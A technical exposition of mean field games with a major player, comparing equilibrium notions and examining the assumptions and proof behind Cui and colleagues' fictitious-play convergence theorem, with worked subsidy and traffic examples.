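The closed-loop definition has good support from finite games. By 2018 there was some doubt whether all the proposed definitions of a Nash equilibrium were equivalent. Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2018), in *Remarks on Nash equilibria in mean field game models*, compared three of them: the closed-loop definition of Carmona and Wang, the pair of master equations for the players' values that Lasry and Lions had just proposed, and the limit of the equilibria of games with $N$ minor players. They prove that if the master equations have smooth solutions, all three lead to the same equilibria and the values in the finite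 game differ from the limit by an amount of order $1/N$. Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, prove that when players jump between finitely many states in continuous time, closed-loop equilibria exist under suitable assumptions and are approximate equilibria of the finite games for all players, including the major one.

Cui and colleagues also use the closed-loop definition. Their minor players see the major player's state but not its current action. If the subsidy in the example is an action, all players move at once and nobody can react to it. If the major player sets the subsidy one step earlier, it is part of the major player's state when the crowd chooses. A policy for the crowd then consists of the share $p(0)$ that goes to A without a subsidy and the share $p(1)$ that goes to A with one. With $p(0)=0.5$ and $p(1)=0.7$, the major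 player's best response is to subsidise, which earns it 6.

But this is not the only Nash equilibrium of the visible game. Suppose the crowd splits evenly whatever the major player does, so $p(0)=p(1)=0.5$. A subsidy would bring the major player only 4, so it does not subsidise and gets 5. The minor players also have no reason to change, because their policy is suboptimal only after a subsidy, which never comes. The same holds for any $p(1)$ up to 0.6. Exploitability is zero both here and in the equilibrium with payoff 6, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

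Game theorists rule out the worse equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection, which means that policies must be best responses from every situation, including those that never arise in play. Solving the Bellman equation at every state ensures this. A little randomness can have the same effect. Suppose the major player orders a subsidy or no subsidy, and with probability 0.1 the opposite happens. Both situations then occur with positive probability, so the minor players' policy must be a best response in both, and $p(1)$ must be 0.7. The major player then earns 5.9 on average by ordering the subsidy and 5.1 by not ordering it.

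### Commitment

In *Mean Field Games with a Dominating Player*, Bensoussan, Chau and Yam (2014) let the major player anticipate that the crowd will change its policy in response, rather than keep applying its old one. For each policy the major player might choose, the minor players optimise against it and against each other until they reach equilibrium. The major player then commits to the policy whose resulting equilibrium it likes best. This solution is also known as a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist who studied markets with a leading firm. Bensoussan and colleagues justify it with the example of a governor, who can set the rules before citizens adapt to them.

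Carmona and Wang object in their 2016 paper that this is not a Nash equilibrium of the game among all $N+1$ players. The finite game it approximates has only the $N$ minor players, with the major player's policy fixed from outside. If the major player can commit to a policy, though, that policy need not be a best response to what the crowd ends up doing.

The simultaneous-move version of the subsidy example shows why. There is no Nash equilibrium with a subsidy, because if 70% of the crowd went to A expecting one, the major player could save its money and earn 7 instead of 6. The only equilibrium has no subsidy, and the major player earns 5. Announcing a subsidy would not change this, because the players can work out that the major player would want to break its word, which would leave those at A with $-0.7$. If it could make a binding promise, giving up the option to earn 7, they would believe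 it and the major player would earn 6, so the power to commit is worth 1.

If the subsidy is visible before anyone moves, the major player earns 6 without people having to trust a promise. If the major player instead pays a year after people have chosen their place, they see no subsidy when they choose, and the major player gains nothing by paying later. Closed-loop policies then give the major player 5 again, whereas a binding contract still gives 6. Laurière describes a line of work on mean field games that builds on contract theory, in which the leader similarly makes a final payment that depends on what each follower has done during the game.

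A difficulty with commitment is that the crowd may have several equilibria for the same policy. Laurière distinguishes an optimistic leader, who expects the equilibrium that is best for the leader, from a pessimistic one, who assumes the worst. The subsidy example has only one equilibrium for each $s$ because the players dislike crowding. Suppose instead that they like company, so that a player's reward at each place is the share of the crowd there, and that the subsidy is 1.2. Without the subsidy, everyone at A, everyone at B and an even split are all equilibria. With it, A is better whatever the others do, so everyone goes there. An optimistic leader does not subsidise and hopes for 10. A pessimistic leader subsidises and is sure of 9, since without the subsidy it might get 0.

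### Which notion fits which situation

The payoffs in the original example, where players dislike crowding, are as follows.

| Notion | What the major player expects of the crowd if it deviates | Payoff if the subsidy is visible first | Payoff if all move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path taken as given | Nothing changes | 5 | 5 |
| Open-loop Nash | The same actions as planned | 5 | 5 |
| Closed-loop Nash | The same policy, applied to what players now see | 6 (or 5, if the crowd would ignore a subsidy) | 5 |
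| Commitment | A new equilibrium among the minor players | 6 | 6 |

Assuming commitment makes sense when the major player's announcements bind it, as when a legislature passes a tax schedule or a firm signs contracts. The assumption overstates the power of a major player that can freely change its mind later. If the crowd can see what such a player does, the closed-loop Nash equilibrium is the better model. Large banks among small ones are a plausible example, since the two groups watch each other and neither sets the rules.

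Open-loop equilibrium fits a crowd that can't observe the major player's state but knows the shocks that affect it. For example, small farmers might know the past weather in a large producer's region but not how much the producer has planted or stored. An equilibrium in which the major player takes the crowd's path as given is harder to defend as a separate notion. It makes sense where it agrees with the open-loop equilibrium, or as an approximation when the major player has little influence on the crowd.

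Bertucci, Lasry and Lions (2020), in *Strategic advantages in mean field games with a major player*, propose another way to model a dominant player. They find Stackelberg equilibria delicate in dynamic games, so they keep the closed-loop Nash equilibrium and build the major player's advantage into the game. In one version, the major player can stop the minor players from controlling their own movement, as a regulator might in an emergency. In another, it can end the game for everyone, for example by closing a market. This second version needs the major player to be able to stop at a random time for them to obtain an equilibrium.

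Their other version makes the minor players more and more short-sighted. In the limit, these players respond only to present conditions, and the model reduces to a single decision problem for the major player, who looks ahead and knows how the crowd will respond. Promises about the future don't influence players who ignore it, so much of the difference between commitment and closed-loop play should disappear in this limit. Bertucci and colleagues suggest the model for climate policy, where a regulator plans over a much longer period than the people whose emissions it wants to reduce.

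The terminology is now largely settled. In Laurière's 2025 overview, a "major-minor" mean field game is one in which all players, including the major one, are in a Nash equilibrium, and a game with commitment is a "Stackelberg" or "leader-follower" mean field game. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) makes the same distinction and, within major-minor games, separates open-loop from closed-loop Nash equilibria. It uses the closed-loop kind, as do Delarue and Mou.

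## What it means for rewards and transitions to be separable

In the general model, the mean field can affect, almost without restriction, where players move, what rewards they receive and how heavily each action is penalized. Cui and colleagues prove convergence of their learning algorithm only for games in which some of these effects are absent. The proof relies on an assumption with four parts. Parts (a) and (b), on transitions and rewards, make a game separable. Part (c) is monotonicity, and part (d) restricts how changes in the major player's policy affect the minor players.

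### Transitions that ignore the crowd

Part (a) requires the transition rules to have the form

$$P(x'\mid x,u,x^0,u^0),\qquad P^0(x^{0\prime}\mid x^0,u^0).$$

The mean field $\mu$ no longer appears in either transition rule. A minor player's next state can still depend on its own state and action and on the major player's. The major player's next state depends only on its own state and action.

People walking through a railway station fit the rule for minor players. Someone who steps left usually ends up on the left, unless the station manager has closed a gate there. Guo and Laurière use crowd motion as an example of a model with such transitions. Their epidemic model does not fit the rule, because the chance of infection rises with the share of people already ill. Their traffic model does not fit either, because jams delay cars.

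Modellers can sometimes represent crowding in the reward instead of the transitions, as in the older traffic models. The drawback is that a jam then lowers drivers' reward but never delays them.

A central bank that sets an interest rate is a major player that fits the rule if tomorrow's rate depends only on today's rate and the bank's decision. A water company whose state is its reservoir level does not fit it, because the level falls faster when more households draw water.

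Cui and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the major player's action, $u^0$, affects the minor players' transitions. They say it does not when they introduce the algorithm, but the rule they then state contains $u^0$. The stated rule is preferable because the proof in their appendix keeps $u^0$ in the minor players' transitions throughout, and the rule also covers games in which the action has no such effect.

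### Rewards that split into two terms

Part (b) requires the rewards to have the form

$$r(x,u,x^0,u^0,\mu)=\tilde r(x,x^0,u)+\bar r(x,x^0,\mu)$$

for a minor player and

$$r^0(x^0,u^0,\mu)=\bar r^0(x^0,\mu)+\tilde r^0(x^0,u^0)$$

for the major player.

Each reward is the sum of a term that depends on the player's own action, marked with a tilde, and a term that depends on the crowd, marked with a bar. Both terms may also depend on the player's own state and the major player's state, but neither can depend on both the action and the crowd.

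In the station, a passenger's reward might penalise the effort of walking, which is smaller when the escalators are running, and the discomfort of standing in a dense crowd. This reward is separable, but it would not be if walking took more effort where the crowd is denser, which is how Guo and Laurière suggest modelling congestion.

The commuters choosing between two roads also have a separable reward. Their state is today's road and their action is tomorrow's, so the negative of the travel time is a crowd term and the action term is zero. If the model treated today's road as the action instead, the travel time would depend on the action and the traffic together. Whether the reward is separable therefore depends on what the modeller calls a state.

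The road authority's reward is separable too, since the cost of a closure does not depend on the traffic. In Cui and colleagues' epidemic game, the government's reward is not separable, because forcing people to take precautions costs the government less when more people are ill.

Cui and colleagues call only the rewards separable, a term that predates their paper. In *Finite mean field games* (2018), the cost of moving from one state to another splits into one part with the player's own movement probabilities and another with the crowd. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) and *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (2021) split rewards the same way. None of these games has a major player, and Cui and colleagues add the major player's state to both parts.

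### What the major player can still do

The major player's state can affect the minor players' rewards and transitions. Its action can affect their transitions in the same step but does not appear in their rewards. For example, a station manager who orders a platform cleared can move people in that step but can't fine them in it.

A modeller can get around this by making the major player's last action part of its state. If the authority orders a toll tonight, the toll is part of tomorrow's state, and drivers pay it then. The payment comes one step late, which matters little if the steps are short.

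A major player can strongly influence the minor players through its state alone. Perrin and colleagues simulate a beach with 100 positions in a ring and a bar at one of them. People want to be near the bar, incur a small penalty for moving, and dislike crowded spots. In one version, the bar closes halfway through the 30 steps with probability one half. This is common noise, which is equivalent to a major player without actions. In the computed equilibrium, some people leave the area around the bar before the possible closing time. They spread out evenly if it closes and come back if it stays open.

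The crowd of minor players can affect the major player's reward, through $\bar r^0$, but not its state. The major player still has a strategic problem to solve, because its state and actions influence which states the minor players move to, which in turn affects its reward.

### The probability of a history splits into two factors

Let $h_t$ stand for the major player's states and actions before time $t$. For a fixed policy of the crowd, $h_t$ determines the mean field at time $t$, so Cui and colleagues rewrite all policies as functions of $h_t$ instead of $\mu$. In a separable game, the probability of a history together with one minor player's state and action is then

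$$\Pr(h_t,x^0_t,x_t,u_t)=\rho_t(h_t,x^0_t)\;\mu_t(x_t\mid h_t)\;\pi_t(u_t\mid x_t,x^0_t,h_t).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability that the major player goes through this history, and $\mu_t(x\mid h_t)$ is the share of minor players in state $x$ if it does. Both follow from step-by-step rules:

$$\rho_{t+1}(h_{t+1},x^0_{t+1})=\rho_t(h_t,x^0_t)\,\pi^0_t(u^0_t\mid x^0_t,h_t)\,P^0(x^0_{t+1}\mid x^0_t,u^0_t),$$

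$$\mu_{t+1}(x'\mid h_{t+1})=\sum_x\mu_t(x\mid h_t)\sum_u\pi_t(u\mid x,x^0_t,h_t)\,P(x'\mid x,u,x^0_t,u^0_t).$$

The minor players' policy does not appear in the rule for $\rho$, and the major player's policy does not appear in the rule for $\mu$. The major player's action does appear in the rule for $\mu$, but only as a known part of the history, so part (a) can let the minor players' transitions depend on it.

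Suppose the authority orders a closure on the first day, the road crew carries it out with probability 0.9, and drivers who see a closed lane choose the second road for the next day with probability $\tfrac14$. The probability that the lane is closed on the second morning and a given driver is on the second road on the third day is $0.9\times\tfrac14=0.225$. If drivers become more cautious and choose the second road with probability $\tfrac1{10}$, the factor 0.9 stays the same and the product falls to 0.09.

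This depends on writing the policies as functions of the history. Suppose the authority's rule is to close the lane whenever more than 40% of drivers are on the second road. As a function of the history, this rule becomes a list of the orders it gives after each history under the drivers' present policy. If all drivers then change their policy, the list stays the same, whereas the 40% rule would lead to different orders. The two forms agree in an equilibrium, because a single driver can't change the traffic, and if the authority deviates, the drivers' lists give the same reactions as their original policy. They can differ during learning, because the policy of the whole crowd changes from round to round.

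The factorization fails if the transitions depend on the crowd. The households' policy then changes how likely the reservoir is to run dry, so $\rho$ depends on both policies. If the crowd affects the minor players' transitions, a deviating player's movement between states also depends on what everyone else does.

### Averaging policies averages the crowds they produce

Cui and colleagues use fictitious play, an algorithm in which each player responds to the average of past play. The algorithm needs an average policy that produces the average of the past crowds. A plain average of the action probabilities does not do this, even in a separable game.

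Suppose the commuters can follow one of two policies. Under policy A, a driver takes the first road every day. Under policy B, a driver takes the second road on the first day and afterwards stays on whichever road they are on. On day two, the share of drivers on the first road is one if everyone follows A and zero if everyone follows B, so the average of the two shares is one half.

Now suppose everyone follows the plain average of A and B. On day one, half the drivers are on each road. Under both policies, drivers on the first road stay there. Drivers on the second road switch under A and stay under B, so under the average half of them switch. On day two, 75% of drivers are on the first road instead of 50%.

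The mistake is to give A any weight on the second road, where nobody who follows A ever is. The correct average weights each policy by the share of its own crowd in the state concerned. For policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ that produce the crowds $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^K$, it is

$$\bar\pi_t(u\mid x,x^0,h)=\frac{\sum_k\mu^k_t(x\mid h)\,\pi^k_t(u\mid x,x^0,h)}{\sum_k\mu^k_t(x\mid h)}.$$

In the example, drivers on either road then stay there, and half the drivers are on the first road, as they should be.

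This always works in a separable game, and the proof is by induction on time. All the policies start from the same distribution. Suppose that at time $t$ the crowd under $\bar\pi$ is the average of the crowds $\mu^k$. By the formula for $\bar\pi$, the share of players who are in state $x$ and take action $u$ is then also the average of the shares under the separate policies. Multiplying these shares by $P(x'\mid x,u,x^0,u^0)$ and summing over $x$ and $u$ gives the next crowd. Since $P$ is the same for every policy once the major player's history is fixed, the next crowd under $\bar\pi$ is again the average. The major player's policies average in the same way, with each one weighted by the probability $\rho$ that it leads to the given history.

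Infection breaks this argument. Suppose that each healthy person falls ill with probability $0.5\,m$, where $m$ is the share of people already ill, and that nobody recovers. The share of ill people at the next step is

$$m+0.5\,m(1-m).$$

Suppose two policies have led to shares of 0.2 and 0.6 by the same day, and people behave identically under both from then on. One step later the shares are 0.28 and 0.72, which average 0.50, while a crowd that starts from the average share of 0.4 reaches 0.52. After another step the average is 0.601 and that crowd's share is 0.645, so the gap more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.044.

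This happens because infections come from meetings between ill and healthy people. If the two crowds are separate, many of the ill people in the sicker crowd meet others who are already ill. Mixing the crowds brings them into contact with more healthy people. Weighting the policies differently cannot correct this, because from that day on both policies, and therefore every average of them, prescribe the same behaviour. Guo and Laurière point out that, in general, a policy recovered from an average of several crowds need not reproduce that average. In their account of fictitious play, the main output is therefore the averaged crowd, and the policy is useful mostly once the algorithm is close to an equilibrium.

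### Monotonicity

If the crowd changes from $\mu'$ to $\mu$, a minor player's reward in a separable game changes by $\bar r(x,x^0,\mu)-\bar r(x,x^0,\mu')$, whatever action the player takes. Cui and colleagues can therefore state part (c) for minor players in terms of $\bar r$ alone. For every state $x^0$ of the major player and any two crowds $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

$$\sum_x\big(\mu(x)-\mu'(x)\big)\big(\bar r(x,x^0,\mu)-\bar r(x,x^0,\mu')\big)\le 0.$$

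This is the Lasry–Lions condition. Roughly, states that gain players must become less attractive compared with states that lose them.

Without separability, one has to check more. Guo and Laurière's version sums the same kind of products over all state-action pairs, using the share of players at each pair. If the reward is separable, the action terms cancel in the difference of rewards. The difference then does not depend on the action, so summing the shares over actions leaves only the share of players in each state.

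In the two-road example with the lane open, only the reward on the second road depends on the traffic. If that road's share is 0.5 in one crowd and 0.25 in the other, the rewards there are $-2$ and $-1.5$, and the sum is $0.25\times(-0.5)=-0.125$. For shares $q$ and $q'$, the sum is $-2(q-q')^2$ with the lane open and $-4(q-q')^2$ with it closed. The condition therefore holds in both states of the authority, as required.

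| Situation | Crowd term $\bar r$ | Sum in the condition | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding cost | $-c\,\mu(x)$ | $-c\sum_x(\mu(x)-\mu'(x))^2$ | Yes |
| Beach with a bar | $-\log\mu(x)$ | No term is positive | Yes |
| Bandwagon, such as a product that is worth more when more people use it | $+c\,\mu(x)$ | $+c\sum_x(\mu(x)-\mu'(x))^2$ | No |
| Two places, each disturbed by noise from the other | $-c$ times the share at the other place | $+2c(q-q')^2$ | No |
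| Staying close to the average position $m$ | $-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(m-x)^2$ | $+\kappa(m-m')^2$ | No |

The noisy neighbours violate the condition even though they dislike crowds. A player escapes the noise by joining the larger group, so this dislike has the same effect as a preference for joining the majority.

Bandwagon effects can create several equilibria. One example is a herd of animals that are safer together. If three places are equally good and better than the rest, there are at least three equilibria, one with the whole herd at each place. Guo and Laurière ran a numerical method from random starting points near each equilibrium. Even from the closest starting points, only 65 to 75% of the runs ended nearest to the equilibrium they had started beside.

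Monotonicity rules this out if the inequality is strict whenever the crowds differ. Suppose the major player's policy is fixed and the minor players have two equilibria, $\pi$ with crowd $\mu$ and $\pi'$ with crowd $\mu'$. Against $\mu$, a player does at least as well with $\pi$ as with $\pi'$, and against $\mu'$ the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities cancels the action terms, since each policy's expected action rewards are the same against either crowd. What remains is

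$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sum_x\big(\mu_t(x)-\mu'_t(x)\big)\big(\bar r(x,x^0_t,\mu_t)-\bar r(x,x^0_t,\mu'_t)\big)\Big]\ge 0,$$

where the expectation is over the major player's path, whose probabilities are the same in both equilibria. Strict monotonicity makes the sum negative wherever the crowds differ, so they must be equal on every path that can occur. The weak inequality is not enough. A game in which all rewards are zero satisfies it, and every policy in that game is an equilibrium.

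Even the strict condition does not guarantee a unique major-minor equilibrium. The subsidy game has strictly monotone crowding costs, yet it has several equilibria when the subsidy is visible first, because the argument does not apply to paths that never occur.

Papers define monotone games differently. Perrin and colleagues call a game monotone only if its reward is also separable. Guo and Laurière include population-independent transitions in the definition and require a strict inequality for any two different distributions over states and actions. A reward that depends on the crowd only through the players' states can't satisfy this condition as written, since two crowds may differ only in their actions. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* requires a strict inequality only between different distributions over states.

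Games that violate these conditions may still be tractable. Perrin and colleagues also tested fictitious play on a game in which players are drawn towards the average position, as in a school of fish. The average enters the transitions, one reward term multiplies the player's action by the distance to the average, and the attraction is not monotone. When they computed best responses exactly, exploitability still fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, the rate their theorem gives for monotone games.

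For the major player, part (c) instead constrains how the policies change over the learning time $\tau$, which is the running time of the algorithm and not the time $t$ inside the game. For each history of the major player, it multiplies the rate of change of the history's probability by the rate of change of $\bar r^0$ as the crowd changes after that history, and it requires that the product not be positive. So if a history becomes more likely, the crowd's behaviour after it must not become better for the major player.

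One can't check this condition from the reward function alone. It holds automatically if the crowd does not affect the major player's reward, but an authority that wants quiet streets can easily violate it. For example, if the authority closes the lane more and more often while drivers increasingly avoid the road when the lane is closed, both rates are positive.

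## Fictitious play and the proof that it converges

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of past play. According to the historical notes of Guo and Laurière, Brown introduced it for ordinary games in 1951, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo brought it to mean field games in 2017. *Finite mean field games* then proved convergence for monotone games with finitely many states. Perrin and colleagues later proved a rate of convergence, with and without common noise, by running the algorithm in continuous time. Cui and colleagues extend Perrin and colleagues' proof to games with a major player who acts, but they need two further conditions that are hard to interpret and check.

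### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm stores an average policy for the crowd and an average policy for the major player. Round $j$ has three steps.

1. Compute a best response for a single minor player, who faces both average policies, and a best response for the major player, who faces the crowd's average policy.
2. For every possible history of the major player, work out where the crowd would be if all minor players used the new best response. Also work out how likely the major player's new best response makes each history.
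3. Mix these results into the old averages, with weight $1/j$ on the new ones.

For the crowd, the last step is

$$\bar\mu^{\,j}_t(x\mid h)=\frac{j-1}{j}\,\bar\mu^{\,j-1}_t(x\mid h)+\frac1j\,\mu^{B,j}_t(x\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history and $\mu^{B,j}$ is the crowd that the new best response produces. The average policy weights each past best response by the share of its own crowd in the state concerned, so that it produces exactly this average crowd.

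The policies depend on the major player's history, which determines the crowd's position, so each best response comes from a finite Bellman table with one row per history. Because these tables soon become too large, Cui and colleagues use history-dependent policies for the proof and a grid of possible crowds for computation.

For the proof, the rounds merge into a continuous learning time $\tau$. The players hold arbitrary policies until $\tau=1$. From then on, each average is the mean of everything up to $\tau$. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a history and the major player's present state under its average policy, and let $\mu$ be the average crowd after that history. Let $m(x,u)$ be the share of minor players who are in state $x$ and take action $u$. A superscript $B$ marks the same quantities under the current best responses. Differentiating the means gives

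$$\frac{d\rho}{d\tau}=\frac{\rho^B-\rho}{\tau},\qquad \frac{d\mu}{d\tau}=\frac{\mu^B-\mu}{\tau},\qquad \frac{dm}{d\tau}=\frac{m^B-m}{\tau}.$$

These equations hold for every step $t$ of the game and every history. The averages always move towards the current best responses, but more and more slowly, because each new response gets less weight as the past grows longer.

### The minor players' half of the proof

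After a given history, a minor player who uses the best response instead of the average policy gains

$$g=\sum_{x,u}\big(m^B(x,u)-m(x,u)\big)\big(\tilde r(x,x^0,u)+\bar r(x,x^0,\mu)\big)$$

at the present step. This can be negative at some steps, since a best response may give up reward now for more later. The minor exploitability is the total gain, weighted by how likely each history is:

$$\mathcal E=\sum_t\sum_{h,x^0}\rho\,g.$$

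This formula already uses part (a) of the assumption, that no transition depends on the crowd. Without it, the probabilities would not factor this way.

$\mathcal E$ depends on $\rho$, $\mu$, $m$ and the best response $m^B$, all of which change over learning time. Since $m^B$ is a maximiser, the envelope theorem implies that its changes have no first-order effect on $\mathcal E$. The proof can therefore hold $m^B$ fixed while differentiating $\rho$, $\mu$ and $m$.

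The change in $\rho$ contributes $\sum\frac{\rho^B-\rho}{\tau}\,g=(\tilde{\mathcal E}-\mathcal E)/\tau$, where $\tilde{\mathcal E}=\sum\rho^B g$ is the minor player's gain $\mathcal E$ with each history weighted instead by its probability under the major player's best response.

The change in $\mu$ affects the rewards. By part (b), separable rewards, only the crowd term $\bar r$ changes, and it does not depend on the action. Summing $m^B-m$ over actions therefore leaves $\mu^B-\mu$, which equals $\tau\,d\mu/d\tau$. The contribution is $\tau M$ with

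$$M=\sum_t\sum_{h,x^0}\rho\sum_x\frac{d\mu(x)}{d\tau}\,\frac{d}{d\tau}\bar r(x,x^0,\mu).$$

Monotonicity, which is part (c) for minor players, implies $M \le 0$. We get this by applying the Lasry–Lions inequality to the crowds at learning times $\tau$ and $\tau+s$, dividing by $s^2$ and letting $s$ go to zero.

Finally, the change in $m$ means that the average policy catches up with the best response. It contributes $-\sum\rho\,g/\tau$, which is $-\mathcal E/\tau$. Altogether,

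$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{d\tau}=\frac{\tilde{\mathcal E}-\mathcal E}{\tau}+\tau M-\frac{\mathcal E}{\tau}.$$

Part (d) of the assumption is the inequality $\tilde{\mathcal E}\le\mathcal E$. With it, $d\mathcal E/d\tau\le-\mathcal E/\tau$, so $\tau\mathcal E$ never increases and $\mathcal E(\tau)\le\mathcal E(1)/\tau$.

In a game without a major player, or with common noise only, $\rho$ never changes, so the first term is zero and the rest is the argument of Perrin and colleagues.

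### The major player's half

The major player's exploitability is what it would gain by switching from its average policy to its best response. Its reward has one term with its own action and one with the crowd, so

$$\mathcal E^0=\sum_t\sum_{h,x^0}\Big[\sum_{u^0}\big(\rho^B\pi^{0,B}-\rho\,\pi^0\big)\,\tilde r^0(x^0,u^0)+\big(\rho^B-\rho\big)\,\bar r^0(x^0,\mu)\Big].$$

The envelope theorem again removes the effect of changes in the best response. The change in the average policy contributes $-\mathcal E^0/\tau$, as before. The other contribution comes from the crowd, which moves while the major player learns. Since $\rho^B-\rho=\tau\,d\rho/d\tau$,

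$$\frac{d\mathcal E^0}{d\tau}=-\frac{\mathcal E^0}{\tau}+\tau N,\qquad N=\sum_t\sum_{h,x^0}\frac{d\rho}{d\tau}\,\frac{d}{d\tau}\bar r^0(x^0,\mu).$$

Monotonicity cannot settle the sign of $N$, because the two factors belong to different players. The major player's half of part (c) does so by decree: it requires every term in the sum to be at most zero. Then $\mathcal E^0(\tau)\le\mathcal E^0(1)/\tau$, and adding the two halves gives the theorem of Cui and colleagues:

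$$\mathcal E_{\text{tot}}=\mathcal E+\mathcal E^0\le\frac{\mathcal E_{\text{tot}}(1)}{\tau}.$$

The proof in their appendix has a misprint. The last line of the calculation for the major player ends in "$=0$", but they call the term non-positive in the next sentence. The line should read "$\le0$", since the assumption does not make $N$ vanish. The same error makes the final inequality for $\mathcal E^0$ an equality when the proof combines the two halves. Neither error affects the theorem.

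In a footnote, Cui and colleagues note that their proof, like the work of Perrin and colleagues, implicitly assumes that the objectives are continuously differentiable in $\tau$. Best responses can jump, for example when two roads become equally fast. The footnote suggests a minimal regularisation to address this, such as a small bonus for randomising. The inequality itself probably doesn't need this regularisation. If the crowd terms are smooth in $\mu$, exploitability has kinks but no jumps, because the best achievable value changes continuously even where the best policy does not. The inequality then holds at almost every learning time, which is enough to keep $\tau\mathcal E_{\text{tot}}$ from increasing.

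Another gap is that the proof treats learning time as continuous, while fictitious play runs in discrete rounds. Perrin and colleagues conjecture that with discrete rounds, the convergence rate for monotone games is only one over the square root of the number of rounds.

### Two conditions on the path of the algorithm

Parts (a) and (b) and the minor players' half of (c) are properties of the model. The two remaining conditions involve $\rho$, $\mu$ and the best responses at each learning time, so they restrict the algorithm's path. One could check both during a run, since the algorithm computes everything that appears in them, but by then the exploitability is also available and shows directly whether the algorithm is converging.

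Part (d) is also not very natural. It requires minor players to have no more to gain on the histories that the major player is turning towards than on the histories it has produced so far. One would often expect the opposite, because minor players may still respond poorly when the major player starts to do something new.

In a remark, Cui and colleagues give a sufficient case for each condition. The major player's half of (c) holds if, as already mentioned, the crowd does not affect the major player's reward, which makes $N=0$. Part (d) holds if the major player does not affect the minor players' rewards or transitions, since $g$ is then the same after every history and the weights don't matter. But the theorem needs both conditions, and if both cases hold, the major player and the crowd don't affect each other. The problem then reduces to an ordinary mean field game and an unrelated decision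 problem for the major player.

Common noise is a better example. If the major player has only one action, its policy never changes, so $\rho^B=\rho$ throughout. Both conditions then hold as equalities even though the major player's state affects everyone. The theorem therefore covers the earlier common-noise result. The paper lacks a natural class of games in which the major player has a real choice, the two sides influence each other, and the conditions are known to hold.

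The proof does not need quite as much as the assumption states. For total exploitability to fall at the rate $1/\tau$, it is enough that

$$\tilde{\mathcal E}-\mathcal E+\tau^2(M+N)\le0.$$

$M$ is negative when crowding costs are strict, so strong crowding could compensate for a violation elsewhere. Cui and colleagues do not pursue this, and turning it into a condition on the model would take more work.

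### Influence in one direction only

The following calculations, which are not in the paper by Cui and colleagues, show that each path condition is unnecessary when influence runs in only one direction.

Suppose first that the major player ignores the crowd, as a road authority might if it schedules lane closures only to suit its maintenance crews. Then $N=0$, and the major player solves the same decision problem in every round. Suppose its best response is always the same policy, which a fixed rule for breaking ties ensures. Its average policy then approaches this best response, with

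$$\rho^B-\rho(\tau)=\frac{\rho^B-\rho(1)}{\tau}.$$

The gains $g$ are bounded because the rewards are. Hence $\tilde{\mathcal E}-\mathcal E=\sum(\rho^B-\rho)\,g$ is at most $C/\tau$ for some constant $C$. Substituting this in the equation for $d\mathcal E/d\tau$ and dropping $\tau M\le0$ gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{d\tau}\le\frac{C}{\tau^2}-\frac{\mathcal E}{\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d(\tau\mathcal E)}{d\tau}\le\frac C\tau,$$

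and therefore

$$\mathcal E(\tau)\le\frac{\mathcal E(1)+C\log\tau}{\tau}.$$

Part (d) has played no role. The price is a logarithm. With $\mathcal E(1)=C=1$, the bound at $\tau=1000$ is about 0.008 instead of 0.001.

The argument also works if the major player's best response stops changing at some later learning time $\tau_0$, even if the crowd affects the major player. From then on, $\rho^B-\rho$ shrinks like $1/\tau$, and so does the major player's exploitability, because its average policy differs from its best response by a weight of only $\tau_0/\tau$. Total exploitability is then of order $(\log\tau)/\tau$, so neither path condition is necessary.

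Suppose instead that the crowd affects the major player but the major player does not affect the crowd. The minor players are then in an ordinary mean field game, (d) holds as an equality and $\mathcal E\le\mathcal E(1)/\tau$. Suppose also that crowding costs are strong enough for the Lasry–Lions sum to be at most $-c$ times the squared distance between the two crowds. The squared distance between $\mu(\tau)$ and the equilibrium crowd is then at most $\mathcal E(\tau)/c$, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt\tau$. Each of the major player's past best responses is optimal against the present crowd up to an error proportional to the distance between the present crowd and the crowd at the time of that response. Averaging these errors over learning time gives a major exploitability of order $1/\sqrt\tau$, without using the major player's half of (c).

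### Learning in the subsidy example

When the major player can subsidise place A and the minor players dislike crowding, each side's choice affects the other's. The minor players see whether there is a subsidy before they choose, and in equilibrium their share at A is 0.7 with the subsidy and 0.5 without it. The major player earns ten times the share at A, less 1 if it subsidises. If the share without a subsidy is 0.5, it therefore prefers to subsidise when the share after a subsidy is above 0.6.

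Suppose that at the start the major player does not subsidise, and the crowd's strategy is to split evenly between A and B without a subsidy and all choose B with one. The even split doesn't change, since both halves are equally well off. After a subsidy, A is the better choice whenever its average share is below 0.7. In the first round that share is 0, so everyone's best response is A, and the new average is $\tfrac12$. Later rounds follow in the same way.

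| Policies in the average | Share at A after a subsidy | Probability of a subsidy | Major player's next best response | Total exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No subsidy | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | No subsidy | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | Subsidy | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Subsidy | 1.14 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | Either (here, subsidy) | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Subsidy | 0.34 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | Subsidy | 0.50 |
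| 100 | 7/10 | 97/100 | Subsidy | 0.03 |

From then on, the share stays within 0.7/n of 0.7, where n is the number of policies in the average, and the probability of a subsidy tends to 1. Play converges to the equilibrium in which the major player earns 6.

Both path conditions fail on the way, at the average of three policies. The crowd's next response raises the share at A after a subsidy from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac34$, which benefits the major player, while the probability of a subsidy rises from 0 to $\tfrac14$. The product in part (c) is therefore positive. For part (d), a minor player who sees a subsidy could gain $\tfrac1{45}$ by always choosing A. This gain has weight zero in $\mathcal E$ because the major player has not yet subsidised, but weight one in $\tilde{\mathcal E}$ because the major player's best response is now to subsidise.

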